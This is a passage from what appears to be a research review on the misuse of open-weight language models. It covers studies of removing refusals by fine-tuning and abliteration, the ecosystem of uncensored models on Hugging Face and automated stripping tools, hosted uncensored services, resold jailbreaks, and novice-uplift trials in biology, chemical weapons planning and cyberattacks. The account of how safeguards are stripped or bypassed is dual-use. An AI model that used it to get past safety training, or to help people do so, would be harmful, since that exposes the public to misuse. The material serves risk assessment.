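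OpenAI's fine-tuning service was an exception, because GPT-4o-mini became safer on average after training on the same harmless examples, although the results varied a lot between copies. The service's log showed a safety check before each tuned model became available, and Fraser and colleagues inferred that OpenAI had added safeguards. The tuned model rarely complied with harmful requests, but when it did, its answers could be nastier than the original's, and one was a death threat. OpenAI also flagged the researchers' account for political campaigning, almost certainly because of their test questions. Murphy and colleagues had used the same service to remove GPT-4o's refusals a few months earlier, so OpenAI's safeguards may have worked better against accidental removal than against deliberate attacks.

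These researchers all did their own fine-tuning. Han and Takahashi (2026), in *Safety Direction Adapter*, tested models that other people had already published. Using 15 sets of test questions, they compared two chat models with their relatives: Meta's Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with eight, and Alibaba's Qwen3-1.7B with four. One of the eight was Meta's raw version, which is not a fine-tune of the chat model and had the largest safety gap. The table shows the average number of points lost relative to the chat model, with and without that raw version. A negative number is an improvement.

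| What the tests measured | Llama, all eight | Llama, without the raw version | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe responses to harmful requests | 4.9 | 3.1 | −0.7 |
| Safe responses to requests about cyberattacks | 4.8 | 0.6 | 2.3 |
| Willingness to answer harmless requests | −2.6 | −2.4 | 20.1 |
| Knowledge and reasoning | 9.5 | 9.0 | 9.2 |

Han and Takahashi conclude that the damage is "not a uniform safety collapse". The fine-tunes lost more general ability than safety, and the Qwen models had mostly become too reluctant to answer harmless questions. The averages also hide large differences, with one Llama fine-tune losing 14 points on harmful requests and another gaining 6.

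We can't tell from these figures how often accidental loss happens, because Han and Takahashi deliberately chose a varied group of models, including some whose makers wanted them to be unsafe. A Llama version whose maker had deliberately removed its refusals scored only 1.9 points below the original on harmful requests. Either the edit did little or such a small chat model wasn't refusing very reliably to begin with. Accidental loss clearly happens, but someone who picks a published fine-tune at random may well find that it still refuses.

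### Does the altered model still work?

In the earlier formula for successful misuse, N × s × r × a × m, s is the share of people who can steer the model, and r is the share whom refusals do not stop. Difficulty of use lowers s, and refusals lower r. An open-weight chat model has a high s because its developer has already done the instruction tuning, and further training or editing then raises r. So when a developer publishes a chat model alongside the raw one, the raw model's difficulty of use protects very little, since a misuser can start from the chat model instead. This assumes that removing refusals does not much change a, the share of people who want something the model can do.

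For ordinary chat models, standard tests mostly support that assumption. Lermen and colleagues found that their altered Llama 2 did very slightly better than the original on two tests of knowledge and common sense. *Can LLMs Reliably Self-Report Adversarial Prefills, and How?* (2026) reports that removing the refusal direction from six models with 8 to 32 billion weights changed their scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, by at most 2.1 points, and by less than one point for five of the six. *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* also found little change in knowledge and mathematics for most models, but it found a consistent drop on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The drop was between 1.0 and 3.5 points among the largest models in each family. The researchers suggest that this is because the test covers subjects close to those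 that models refuse, such as conspiracy theories.

Multiple-choice tests can miss damage to written answers. When Dombrowski and colleagues asked their altered Llama models harmless trivia questions and had another model grade the replies, fine-tuning had typically lowered quality by 10 to 30 percentage points, with smaller losses in larger models. Removing the refusal direction caused almost no loss. An attacker can choose this less damaging and cheaper method, so the larger losses reflect careless fine-tuning more than any unavoidable effect of removing refusals.

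The losses are harder to avoid in reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer. Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the refusal direction from four of them, with 7 to 20 billion weights. The models complied with more harmful requests, but the method was less reliable than on ordinary chat models, and scores on harmless reasoning tests typically fell by 5–30% of their original value. One possible reason is that a reasoning model can start refusing at any point in its chain of thought, so refusal is harder to separate from the reasoning. These results are the best evidence that removing refusals makes a model less capable, and they concern the type of model that now matters most. However, they come from fairly small models and one editing method. Murphy and colleagues fine-tuned a larger reasoning model and found that it typically still gave detailed answers, some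 of them with reasoning.

Removing refusals can also change a model in ways that ability tests do not detect. *Abliteration Is Not a Scalpel* (2026) compared a Gemma and a Qwen model with versions edited to remove refusals, using a decision-making task. The original models made all 10,800 of their decisions without refusing, yet the edited versions still decided differently. The edited Gemma expressed less confidence than the original, and the edited Qwen expressed more. Neither change made the model better at the task, but an agent that runs on an edited model can make slightly different decisions from one that runs on the original.

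None of these tests measures how well the altered model performs the harmful task. Young cites an experiment in which removing a refusal direction raised unsafe compliance from 10% to 47%, while the model's score on a security task rose only from 0.46 to 0.50. We would expect such a small gain if refusals had not been hiding much ability on that task.

An attacker who judges a model only by how rarely it refuses may get a worse model. One of Murphy and colleagues' versions of the DeepSeek model refused only 1.7% of requests and scored over 93% for harmfulness, a higher score than that of the version they chose to report. When they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning altogether and that the answers were much worse.

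## How much effort do ready-made modified models and tools save?

Someone who wants a chat model without refusals now needs little effort to get one, because other people have already removed the refusals and published the results. Thousands of these uncensored models are free to download from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open-weight models, and many will run on a laptop. The most capable ones still need expensive hardware, but by 2026 companies were renting out access to some of them. So far, though, there is more evidence of people using these models for erotic role-play than for serious crime.

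### How one upload spreads

The AI security company 10a Labs (2026), in *Uncensored Open-weight Models*, traced these models from first upload to finished application. On Hugging Face, it found at least 1,055 producers, who remove a model's refusals, and at least 1,011 redistributors, who compress the modified models to run on ordinary computers. Only 24% of the producers did both.

Redistributors compress modified models, mostly by quantization, and don't seem to coordinate with the models' producers. After a producer uploads a model, a redistributor's partly automated system converts it, sometimes because a user asked. The busiest redistributor runs a public request page with about 3,000 discussions.

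10a Labs counted 3,471 original uncensored models and 8,164 compressed copies, or about 2.4 copies per original. Other people had made roughly 1,800 copies of one producer's 192 models, or about 9 per model, while everyone else's originals averaged about 1.9.

Deleting an original model therefore does little to make it unavailable. Action against redistributors might do more, since three accounts made 52% of the copies. One of those accounts, which had published 936 copies, has since disappeared from Hugging Face, but 10a Labs reports that copies of its models survive elsewhere.

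A downloaded model also needs software to run it. On GitHub, a website where programmers share code, 10a Labs found 1,643 applications that used, recommended or defaulted to an uncensored model. More than a third are general chatbots. About 110, some of them also chatbots, mention the messaging app Telegram, where users can type to a bot. One family of models appears in 30% of the applications, mainly because a popular registry offers it ready to install.

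New applications rose from about 30 a month in mid-2024 to between 140 and 188 a month in late 2025. The rise began around the time the registry matured, months before anyone released the tool that automated refusal removal. 10a Labs concluded that developers respond more to how easy models are to install than to how many exist. The timing is consistent with this, but people were building more AI applications of every kind in 2025, which may explain part of the rise.

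### Two counts of uncensored models

A year earlier, Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, counted 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. The site hosted over 700,000 models, far too many to install and test, so the researchers collected 17,104, mostly by searching for words such as "uncensored" and for the names of well-known open models.

Many models have incomplete descriptions, so Lin, Li and colleagues also looked at which models and datasets each one was built from. An uncensored model trained further on toxic text is probably still uncensored, even if nothing in its description suggests so. The researchers mapped these relationships as a network, then trained a program on 2,436 models whose status they already knew. In cross-validation, which tested the program on known models left out of its training, it classified nearly 99% correctly, compared with 74%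 for keyword matching.

They also asked a sample of models harmful questions. The 84 models that the program had labeled uncensored answered 69% of the questions on average, compared with 23% for 22 ordinary models. So a model with this label may still refuse fairly often.

10a Labs searched with 55 terms, some in Chinese or Japanese, and collected everything that 15 prolific producers published. GPT-5 sorted the 17,727 results and rejected 30% as irrelevant. Nobody checked its decisions by hand, so the error rate is unknown.

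| | 2025 count | 2026 count |
|---|---|---|
| Period in which the models appeared | March 2022 to mid-2025 | January 2024 to early March 2026 |
| Includes raw models that nobody trained to refuse | Yes | No |
| Compressed copies | 8,647 | 8,164 |
| Everything else | 2,951 | 4,018 |
| Total | 11,598 | 12,182 |

(The 4,018 consists of the 3,471 originals and 547 models that people made by merging others.)

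The figures of 3,471 and 11,598 differ mainly because the larger one includes compressed copies. The totals nearly match when both include them, but this is partly coincidence. The 2025 count ended before production surged that November, and the 2026 count left out anything published before 2024. The definitions also differ. Lin, Li and colleagues counted any model without proper safeguards, while 10a Labs counted only those whose safety behavior someone had deliberately changed. *Uncensored AI in the Wild* (Sokhansanj, 2025) reports a third count of 8,608.

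### What a download count shows

The models in the 2025 count were downloaded about 179 million times in total, an average of 15,461 each. A typical model had far fewer downloads. Only 8% had more than 10,000, and the ten most popular accounted for nearly half of the total.

Five of those ten are raw models, together downloaded about 50 million times. Two more are chat models that the French company Mistral published itself. Much of the total therefore has nothing to do with removing refusals. People download raw models for many reasons, including research and building their own assistants.

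Lambert and Brand (2026) explain in *The ATOM Report* that Hugging Face counts any request for a model's files as a download. Bots, automated software tests and repeated requests all inflate the count, particularly for small models. This may be how a raw model with only 125 million weights, too weak to be much use as an assistant, reached 5.7 million downloads. The count can also be too low, because a company may download a model once and serve thousands of customers from its own copy. Lambert and Brand nevertheless found that downloads correlate strongly with other measures of use. Download counts are therefore a reasonable guide to which models are popular, but they can't show how many people use a model or what for.

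### Removing refusals without knowing how

By 2024, removing a model's refusals was already cheap, but producers of uncensored models still needed some knowledge of how models work internally. In November 2025, a free tool automated the job. According to 10a Labs, producers published about 89 original uncensored models a month over the previous 22 months. Over the next four and a half months, they published about 338 a month, and the number of producers rose from roughly 640 to over 1,055.

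The tool accounts for 54% of the originals published in early 2026. If its share was similar throughout, producers were making about 155 a month by other or unidentified methods, which is also well above the earlier average. So the tool probably accounts for most, but not all, of the increase.

The Irish Times' *AI guardrails stripped from Meta and Google models in minutes* (2026) reports that *Financial Times* journalists used the tool to remove the refusals from Meta's Llama 3.3 in under ten minutes, without specialist hardware. The tool's developer told them he had removed the refusals from Google's Gemma 4 within 90 minutes of its release. By his own count, people had used the tool to make more than 3,500 models, which had been downloaded 13 million times. In Michigan Public's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* (2026), Noam Schwartz, head of the AI security company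 Alice, said the work used to require a senior data scientist and now requires a laptop costing about $400.

The least skilled users don't need to spend even ten minutes, because they can download a model that someone else has modified. The tool matters to them mostly because it makes uncensored versions of new models available sooner, and for more models. It may not work equally well on all of them, since Young found that some recent models resist this kind of editing better than their predecessors.

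### Renting instead of downloading

Hardware still limits what people can run at home. At four bits per weight, a model with 2.8 trillion weights takes up 1.4 terabytes, so it would need at least 18 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each. *Guardrails Under Test*, an article published by the Combating Terrorism Center at West Point in July 2026, calls this "a logistics barrier rather than a safety property" and warns that somebody could offer a frontier model stripped of its safeguards as a hosted service, open to anyone with an account.

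By September, a startup in Palo Alto was selling browser access to altered versions of large open-weight models, including the Chinese model GLM-5.3, according to SC Media's *Abliteration.ai launches service for uncensored AI models*. Gizmodo's *While AI Industry Frets Over Safeguards, One Company Is Building a Model* reports that the startup openly advertises its models' lack of refusals. Another company commissioned an uncensored model from a well-known hobbyist and charges $0.20 per million input tokens for its uncensored service, 10a Labs reports. Redistributors then made 73 copies of the commissioned model, so people can also get it for free.

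The models for rent are not far behind the best closed ones. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK government's AI Security Institute, puts the gap on cybersecurity tasks at 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. When GLM-5.2 came out in June, Axios' *China's new open-source model accelerates AI hacking threat* (2026) reported that it rivaled leading American models at working as an agent and cost about half as much to run. In Anthropic's tests, its successor, GLM-5.3, wrote working attacks on known browser flaws in 12% of attempts.

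A host can still monitor its customers and close their accounts, but a company that sells access to models that don't refuse requests may not do so.

### Borrowed jailbreaks

Someone who wants to misuse a closed model usually needs a jailbreak, a prompt that gets a model to comply with a request it would normally refuse. Finding one that works reliably can take a lot of trial and error, but some models are very easy to jailbreak. *Guardrails Under Test* describes a trial of 27 models, 23 of them open-weight, by Tech Against Terrorism, an organisation that studies terrorists' use of technology. When the testers changed only the stated purpose, from causing harm to doing research, compliance rose from 17% to 42%. They asked each question once, with no follow-up.

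Once one person finds a jailbreak, others can paste it in, much as they can with the URIAL prompt for raw models. A seller can also hide the prompt from the customer. SecureWorld's *Uncensored AI Service Tied to Grok, Despite Its No-Jailbreak Claims* describes a service marketed to criminals, with plans from free to $99 a month. The seller claimed it was "not a jailbreak wrapped around someone else's API", but researchers who examined its code and built-in instructions found that it relied on Grok, xAI's hosted model.

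Uncensored weights are more durable than jailbreaks because a downloaded model keeps working for as long as somebody has a copy. A service that relies on a jailbreak may suddenly stop working if the developer retrains the hosted model, filters its output or cuts off the reseller.

### What criminals have been found using

Sellers on underground forums advertised WormGPT, an early chatbot for criminals, as running on GPT-J, a raw model with 6 billion weights. If they were telling the truth, GPT-J's difficulty of use didn't stop someone from turning it into a product. But sellers in this market are not reliable sources, as the Grok case shows.

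Lin, Li and colleagues searched three underground forums and found 32 listings that involved uncensored models. Twenty advertised applications, and in the other 12, experienced users explained how to build a free alternative. The main purposes were erotic role-play, malicious code and hacking. The researchers searched by model name, so they would have missed sellers who did not name the model.

They also confirmed that 52 commercial websites ran on uncensored models. Of these, 37 offered sexual role-play and 10 offered help with hacking or malicious code. One role-play service had more than 14,000 active users, and journalists had reported that it hosted prompts involving child sexual abuse.

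The two studies disagree about what share of the free applications on GitHub are malicious. 10a Labs classified 411 of its 1,643 (25%) as explicitly malicious. The earlier study, by Lin, Li and colleagues, found only 14 among 229 (6%), all of them for sexual role-play or stories. Some of the difference may reflect real change, but 10a Labs also used a broad definition, which covered anything designed to exploit the absence of safeguards. Its collection included only 257 cybersecurity tools and 9 malware generators, so at least 145 of the 411 malicious applications were neither. The methods also differed. Two security professionals read through the applications in the earlier study, whereas 10a Labs relied on GPT-5.

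Evidence about violence is weaker. Michigan Public reports that someone in a pro-Islamic State chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research a bombing, and that a user on a cybercrime forum recommended the automated tool to someone planning scam calls. Neither example shows that the model helped. Tech Against Terrorism has recorded more than 30 real plots or attacks in which AI gave practical help, linked to more than 70 deaths, but that count covers all kinds of AI tools.

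Some of the best-documented criminal hacking with AI involved a closed model. In *GLM-5.2, not Mythos, is the real security emergency*, Saxe cites two cases reported by Anthropic in which attackers used the company's hosted coding agent to do much of the work. Saxe argues that open-weight models could give criminals the same help in private. Anthropic could report those attacks because it could see them, but nobody can monitor a model running on a criminal's own computer. The shortage of known attacks using open-weight models is therefore weak evidence that they are rare.

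### Who else wants a model that never refuses?

Most people who download an uncensored model are probably not planning a crime. Lin, Li and colleagues looked at how developers described the models in their count. About 30% mentioned sexual role-play, and under 4% mentioned offensive cybersecurity. Sexual fiction for adults is legal in many places, and some users dislike having innocent requests refused.

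Modified models also have professional uses. Security researchers need to reproduce attacks to defend against them, and ordinary chat models may refuse to help. Police could use an uncensored model to simulate a terrorist plot. The automated tool's developer sees models as neutral tools and objects to a few companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

These uses are a good reason not to treat every uncensored model as a tool for crime. They don't make the models safer, because a novelist and a fraudster can download the same file. They also help sustain the supply, since many producers and redistributors serve people with no harmful purpose.

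Hugging Face's rules prohibit models designed for malicious code or unauthorised access, but removing a model's refusals does not by itself show that it was designed for either. Stokel-Walker (2026) reports in *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models* that the site took down a version of GLM-5.3 in October whose name advertised offensive hacking, but left up other altered models from the same uploader, including another version of GLM-5.3. In July, the site hosted more than 6,500 models with tags such as "uncensored".

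### What still stops a beginner?

Almost anyone can get the models, since they are free and easy to find. Hardware and technical knowledge are smaller obstacles than they used to be, because a beginner can install a small model on a laptop or pay monthly to use a large one.

The easiest models to run are also the least capable. About 41% of the repositories in 10a Labs' collection hold models with 3 to 8 billion weights, which are small enough for a home computer but contain less knowledge than the largest open-weight models. These small models are good enough for writing spam or erotic fiction. A beginner who wants expert advice would do better with a large hosted model, but would have to trust the host not to keep records.

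Choosing a model also takes some judgment. Tech Against Terrorism tested two stripped models, which complied with 89% and 100% of harmful requests, but *Guardrails Under Test* also notes that stripped models can perform measurably worse than the originals. With thousands to choose from, a beginner may go by popularity or by an uploader's claims about how rarely a model refuses, neither of which is a good guide to whether its answers are right.

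## Do novices get further with a usable model?

Novices probably do get further with a usable model, but no published trial appears to have tested this directly by giving a raw model to one group and a chat model to another. Several trials have compared people who had a chat model with people who had only the internet. In trials with models from mid-2025, novices who had a chat model did much better on difficult biology questions but were no more likely to complete a series of laboratory tasks.

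### The missing comparison

In an uplift study, similar people attempt the same task with different resources. Usually one group has the internet and the other has the internet and a language model. The uplift is the difference between their results. The internet-only group is essential because much of the information a model can provide is also on the web. Researchers assign people to groups at random so that the most able or motivated ones don't all end up with the model.

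Measuring usability friction takes a third group, which would have the internet and a raw model. The chat model in the trial should be built from that same raw model, so that both learned the same things in pretraining. It also shouldn't refuse, or the trial would measure refusal as well as difficulty of use. If p is the share of a group that succeeds, the protection that difficulty of use provides is

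p(chat) − p(raw) = [p(chat) − p(internet)] − [p(raw) − p(internet)]

Trials have estimated the chat model's uplift, which is the increase in success rate over using the internet alone, but the raw model's uplift is unknown. Suppose (with invented numbers) that 10% of people succeed with the internet alone, 13% with a raw model and 25% with a chat model. The chat model's uplift is then 15 percentage points and the raw model's is 3, so difficulty of use reduces uplift by 12 points.

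The existing trials can still provide a rough upper limit on how much uplift difficulty of use prevents. People who find a raw model useless can go back to searching the web, so they should do about as well as people who never had it. If so, the second bracket is zero or more, and difficulty of use can't prevent more than the chat model's whole uplift. The limit is rough because a raw model could also waste people's time or mislead them.

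### A "Base" model that was not raw

A hackathon at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology resembles part of the missing comparison. For *Will releasing the weights of future large language models grant widespread access*, Gopal, Helm-Burger and colleagues (2023) asked 17 people to work out how to obtain the virus behind a historical pandemic. The researchers chose a virus they thought very unlikely to cause another pandemic, because people now have some immunity to it. Participants spent one to three hours questioning two versions of Llama-2-70B, called "Base" and "Spicy".

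The second was Spicyboros, an uncensored model that its developers had made for about $200. Gopal and colleagues trained it further on virology papers for about $20, but this training made no appreciable difference. They told participants to state their pretended intentions openly, and 11 of the 17 followed this instruction closely. The "Base" model almost always refused such requests, while Spicyboros nearly always tried to help, often after a remark about ethics or the law. All but one of the participants found Spicyboros much more helpful.

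However, the model labeled "Base" was Meta's chat version, which had already received instruction tuning and safety training. Both models were therefore easy to use, and the study compared one that refused with one that did not. It provides no evidence about how well participants would have done with the raw Llama-2-70B.

No participant obtained everything needed for a complete plan, though one came very close. Whenever participants missed something, the researchers tried Spicyboros themselves and found that it could supply the missing information if asked the right question. They estimated that it could take a user through the easiest route in 30 minutes, provided the user could recognise and ignore its wrong answers. Even without refusals, the participants had trouble knowing what to ask, and they often couldn't recognise wrong answers, so they wasted considerable time on false facts and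 made-up references.

The study's biggest weakness is that it had no internet-only group. Gopal and colleagues acknowledge that online resources and scientific papers already contain enough information for someone with the right skills to map out several routes. Their participants could also search the web during the exercise. Without a comparison group, nobody can say how much of what participants learned depended on the model.

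The study isn't a clean test of novices either, because its participants ranged from complete non-experts to graduate students in synthetic biology. Each participant also used both models and could carry ideas from one to the other, and one used a suggestion from Spicyboros to get past the other model's refusals. The study is reasonable evidence that removing refusals from an open-weight model makes it more forthcoming. Its larger conclusion is a forecast that releasing the weights of more capable models will spread the ability to acquire biological weapons.

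### Eight weeks in a laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the largest laboratory trial so far, held in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. The research organisation Active Site recruited 153 people, most of them undergraduates, for 39 four-hour sessions. None had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. Active Site randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet alone and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. The companies' safety classifiers, separate programs that screen for dangerous content, were off.

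The three core tasks were growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Together they modelled how someone might build a virus from a known genetic sequence. The organisers set only the goals, and participants had to work out the methods and choose materials from a list that included irrelevant ones.

Four of the 77 people with models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). This difference is far too small to suggest that models made people worse at the tasks, since one more success in the first group and one fewer in the second would have reversed it.

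The result surprised many experts. Before the trial, specialists and superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions) had expected 27% of the group with models to succeed, compared with 12% of the other group. The organisers had assumed a larger gap, 40% against 19%, when they decided how many people to recruit. Because so few people finished, the trial had little statistical power (the chance of detecting a real effect). Hong and colleagues calculate that it had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling.

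An analysis done after the trial pooled the results of all five tasks to get a more sensitive estimate. It suggests that models make success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62. For someone with a 10% chance of success without a model, that means about 14% with one, and plausibly anything from 7% to 26%. The estimated probability that models help at all is 86%. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* says that the organisation deliberately made the conditions very challenging, and that the result gives some confidence that there was no large effect.

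The models did seem to help people get started. Hong and colleagues divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of those steps, a larger share of people reached the step in the group with models than in the internet-only group. On the cell-growing task, 69% of the group with models succeeded, compared with 55% of the internet-only group, and they did so about six days sooner. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance overall but reached it among people who attended nearly every session.

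Without any model, 55% succeeded at growing cells. The organisers had expected this to be hard for beginners, who normally learn it by watching a mentor and practicing. Hands-on skill was a smaller obstacle to that task than they had assumed, though the other two core tasks were harder than expected. Nobody in the trial had to acquire materials or set up a laboratory, and the organisers simplified some of the work. Even the few people who succeeded had therefore not shown that they could manage a whole project alone.

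In the earlier formula for successful misuse, a usable model raises s, the share of people who can steer it. The trial suggests that usable models in mid-2025 did not greatly raise m, which includes hands-on skill. If they added so little to the completion rate, the difficulty of using their raw versions could not have deprived these participants of much help.

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) describes an earlier and much smaller trial with a more encouraging result. Ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, a U.S. government research centre, were asked to get bacteria to produce a particular protein. None had worked in a biology laboratory. Three of the five people with OpenAI's o1 model succeeded on the first attempt, compared with one of the five who had only the internet.

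With only ten people, chance could easily produce such a gap. If the model made no difference and four of the ten were going to succeed anyway, random assignment would put at least three of them in the group with the model about 26% of the time. The researchers also helped participants who got stuck, for example by suggesting how to word a prompt, which makes the result harder to interpret. The paper says that three of the five internet-only participants had succeeded after a second attempt, but its counts (one on the first attempt and one more on the second) add up to two. Romero-Severson and colleagues present the study as a pilot and do not claim to have measured the size of any uplift.

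### Larger gains at a computer

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) found much more uplift when novices did tasks that required no laboratory work. The study came from Scale AI, which supplies data and tests to AI developers, and the biosecurity organisation SecureBio. Participants did eight sets of difficult questions and coding tasks, and had up to 13 hours for some of them. They could use several leading models or, in the comparison condition, only the internet.

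The headline result is that novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate. The 95% range, 2.63 to 6.87, is for an odds ratio, and the 4.16 seems to be one too. The odds of a correct answer are the chance of getting it right divided by the chance of getting it wrong. Zhang and colleagues put accuracy without models at about 5%, which gives odds of 0.05 / 0.95 ≈ 0.053. Multiplying by 4.16 gives 0.219, and converting back gives

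0.219 / (1 + 0.219) ≈ 18%

This agrees with the researchers' figure of over 17% for novices with models. Accuracy therefore rose by a factor of about three and a half, still a large effect. A raw model's difficulty of use could matter much more here than in the laboratory results, since an unusable version of the same models could have reduced the gain by as much as 12 or 13 percentage points.

On a test of practical virology questions, novices with models averaged 28%, compared with 5% for novices without them and 22% for experts who had the internet but no models. Novices with models beat the experts on three of the four tests that both groups took. The comparison is a little unfair to the experts because they had 15 to 30 minutes per question, while the study aimed to give novices ample time.

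Ten people with backgrounds such as English or philosophy did all the written tests, sometimes with models and sometimes without. Another 47, who had scientific or technical backgrounds and could program, did the coding tasks, usually one each. Ten people is a small sample for generalising about novices, although each answered many questions and could be compared with and without models. On one long virology task, models gave no advantage. The organisers had given every participant the main scientific paper behind the task, which may have spared the internet-only group a search that a model would have helped with. They had also accidentally left out part of the instructions.

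### Was the problem hands or advice?

The two larger studies tested models from around the same time, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4. The age of the models therefore can't explain why one study found so much more uplift than the other. Los Alamos used the oldest model of the three studies and found a larger apparent effect than Active Site, but its tiny sample is enough to explain that.

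The kind of task is a more likely reason. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of the field, compares the two larger studies and suggests that uplift may be much greater for digital analysis than for physical work. A computer-based task often requires only a written answer, while in a laboratory a person also has to carry out that answer correctly, notice when something has gone wrong and try again. Active Site's main measure also counted only people who succeeded at all three core tasks, so it left out a lot of partial progress.

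But a lack of hands-on skill was only part of the problem. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and colleagues (2026) went back to participants' laboratory notebooks and conversations with the models. They concentrated on an early part of the DNA task that people could do entirely on a computer: choosing the right components and a way to join them.

By the original count, 56 of the 77 people with models had asked for the right components, yet only 12 completed the task. It looked as if most had failed at the bench. The notebooks revealed that many of the 56 had requested several components, including the right ones, and then used the wrong ones. By the last attempt, only 33 people were using the right components, and four of those were using the wrong method. That left 29 who could possibly have succeeded:

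12 / 56 ≈ 21%, but 12 / 29 ≈ 41%

So the success rate for the hands-on part was perhaps twice what the first figures implied. It might have been lower if everyone had got the computer work right, since those who did may also have been better in the laboratory. Rodriguez and colleagues, who worked with researchers from the think tank RAND, found that the models had often given incorrect advice, as Hong and colleagues had also noticed. People with models submitted their first requests for materials sooner than the others, but were no more likely to request the right ones.

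If bad advice was part of the problem, better models could fix that part without novices becoming more skilled at lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the most important mistakes and handle poorly written prompts much better. Either improvement might raise the uplift in a new trial. Nobody appears to have published a comparable laboratory trial with 2026 models, so the best evidence about novices' hands-on work is more than a year old.

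Replacing that evidence takes a long time. One of the Active Site trial's authors, writing for the AI evaluation organisation METR (2026), reports that a team of four spent more than a year and $1.9 million on it. Four new frontier models came out while the trial was running. The author thinks that future trials could be faster, and that finding enough capable staff is a bigger problem than the cost.

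The delay also affects what the result means for open-weight models. The trial used closed models, which someone planning misuse couldn't have downloaded. But open-weight models were only months behind closed ones on cybersecurity tests in 2026, and if the gap in biology is similar, open-weight models caught up with the trial's models some time ago.

### Weapons plans and cyberattacks

Planning falls between exam questions and laboratory work, and researchers have found uplift in planning for some subjects but not for others. Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues (2026), in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models*, tested an unreleased model for Amazon with 527 non-experts, who wrote plans, on paper only, for attacks using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear materials. Experts graded the plans without knowing which participants had used the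 model.

Some participants wrote a plan with the model from the start, and others used it to revise a plan they had already written. The researchers counted uplift as confirmed only if both groups did significantly better on the same measure, by at least 10% of the scale. Only radiological plans met that standard, and the biological ones showed the least effect. Amazon then gave the model further safety training and updated its content filters. When the researchers tested the model again, it no longer exceeded the limits.

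The chemical results show why evaluating a model's answers can't replace an uplift trial. Experts rated 69% of the model-assisted chemical plans as reflecting instruction at an expert's level or better, but the study did not confirm any uplift for chemical attacks. Good instructions add little if people can find equally good ones online or can't use them to improve their plans. The study also set a strict standard for confirming uplift, so there could have been real gains that were too small to meet it. For example, models seemed to help people revise the practical side of chemical plans, but not the science.

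Other planning exercises have also produced conflicting results. Gupta and colleagues cite a RAND exercise in which 15 teams planned biological attacks with or without models from 2023. The models made no significant difference. Zhang and colleagues describe later trials in which Anthropic found notable uplift on plans for acquiring biological weapons, which contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. The gap of about two years between the models may explain the difference, but the tasks and scoring methods also differed.

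The results of a cybersecurity trial were more like Active Site's, although the trial required no laboratory skills. The UK's AI Security Institute commissioned RAND to run it between September 2025 and January 2026. Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, asked 157 participants to carry out three simulated attacks and gave half of them access to leading models. Almost nobody completed the harder attacks, with or without AI. On the easiest, the completion rate was 18 percentage points higher with AI among novices and 5 points higher among people with technical skills. The differences in completing whole attacks were generally not statistically significant.

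In the cybersecurity trial, novices gained most on the first questions of each attack. Aguirre and colleagues call this "onboarding" uplift, and think the models gave people some basic skills, the motivation to continue, or both. Active Site's participants also started more tasks and completed more steps when they had models, but they didn't finish more often. Physical skill can't explain why novices fell short in the cybersecurity trial. A long task with many chances to fail seems enough to keep novices from finishing, even when a model helps with individual steps.

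Early help could still matter for misuse. Someone who would have given up on the first day may now spend weeks on a project, and some of those people will succeed if they have unlimited time. They may also be easier to catch, because longer projects usually involve more purchases, questions and mistakes. These trials can't settle whether early help matters for misuse, because all of them stopped people after a fixed time and none measured the risk of detection.

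### Difficulty that instruction tuning does not remove

People often fail to get the best out of chat models too. METR points out that a human trial measures the combined effect of what a model can do and how well participants can use it. Everyone in Active Site's trial had four hours of training in using language models before the organisers assigned them to groups. People in the group with models sent an average of 23 prompts a day, but 40% never uploaded an image in eight weeks. A photograph might have helped a model to spot what was wrong with an experiment.

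Using a model more did not clearly help. Total use over the trial ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens. On the cell-growing task, neither the amount of text exchanged with the models nor the number of images uploaded predicted who would succeed. This is weaker evidence than a trial that randomly assigned people to use models more or less, because people who were struggling may have asked for more help, which would hide any benefit. Still, it suggests that urging novices to use a model more would not be enough.

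Both groups rated YouTube as the most helpful resource, above any single model. A video can show how to hold an instrument or what healthy cells look like, which is hard to convey in text. Over the weeks, people with models found them less helpful, while people without them became more convinced that a model would have helped. Prior experience with language models did not clearly affect how much people benefited.

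While preparing the Los Alamos trial, the researchers let volunteers talk to a version of ChatGPT that could use video and sound. Its instructions often included pressing a red button on machines that had none. Switching to the text-based o1 model seemed to solve the problem, but some participants complained that its long answers slowed them down.

Refusals also caused difficulty in some trials. In the cybersecurity trial, half of the people with AI access met at least one refusal, and 40% of those had to follow up three or more times. An uncensored model would have spared them these refusals. In the Scale AI and SecureBio study, about 90% of participants with models gave no indication of having trouble with safeguards. The researchers conclude that safeguards hardly hinder such use, but some participants may have had trouble they didn't mention.

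Many of these problems would probably be worse with a raw model. Someone who doesn't think to upload a photograph is unlikely to think of writing three worked examples, and a novice who can't spot a wrong answer from a chat model will do no better with text that may not even be an answer. But some problems wouldn't change, because a chat model and a well-prompted raw model both describe a technique in words, and neither can guide a person's hands.

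### Do the models do better without the novices?

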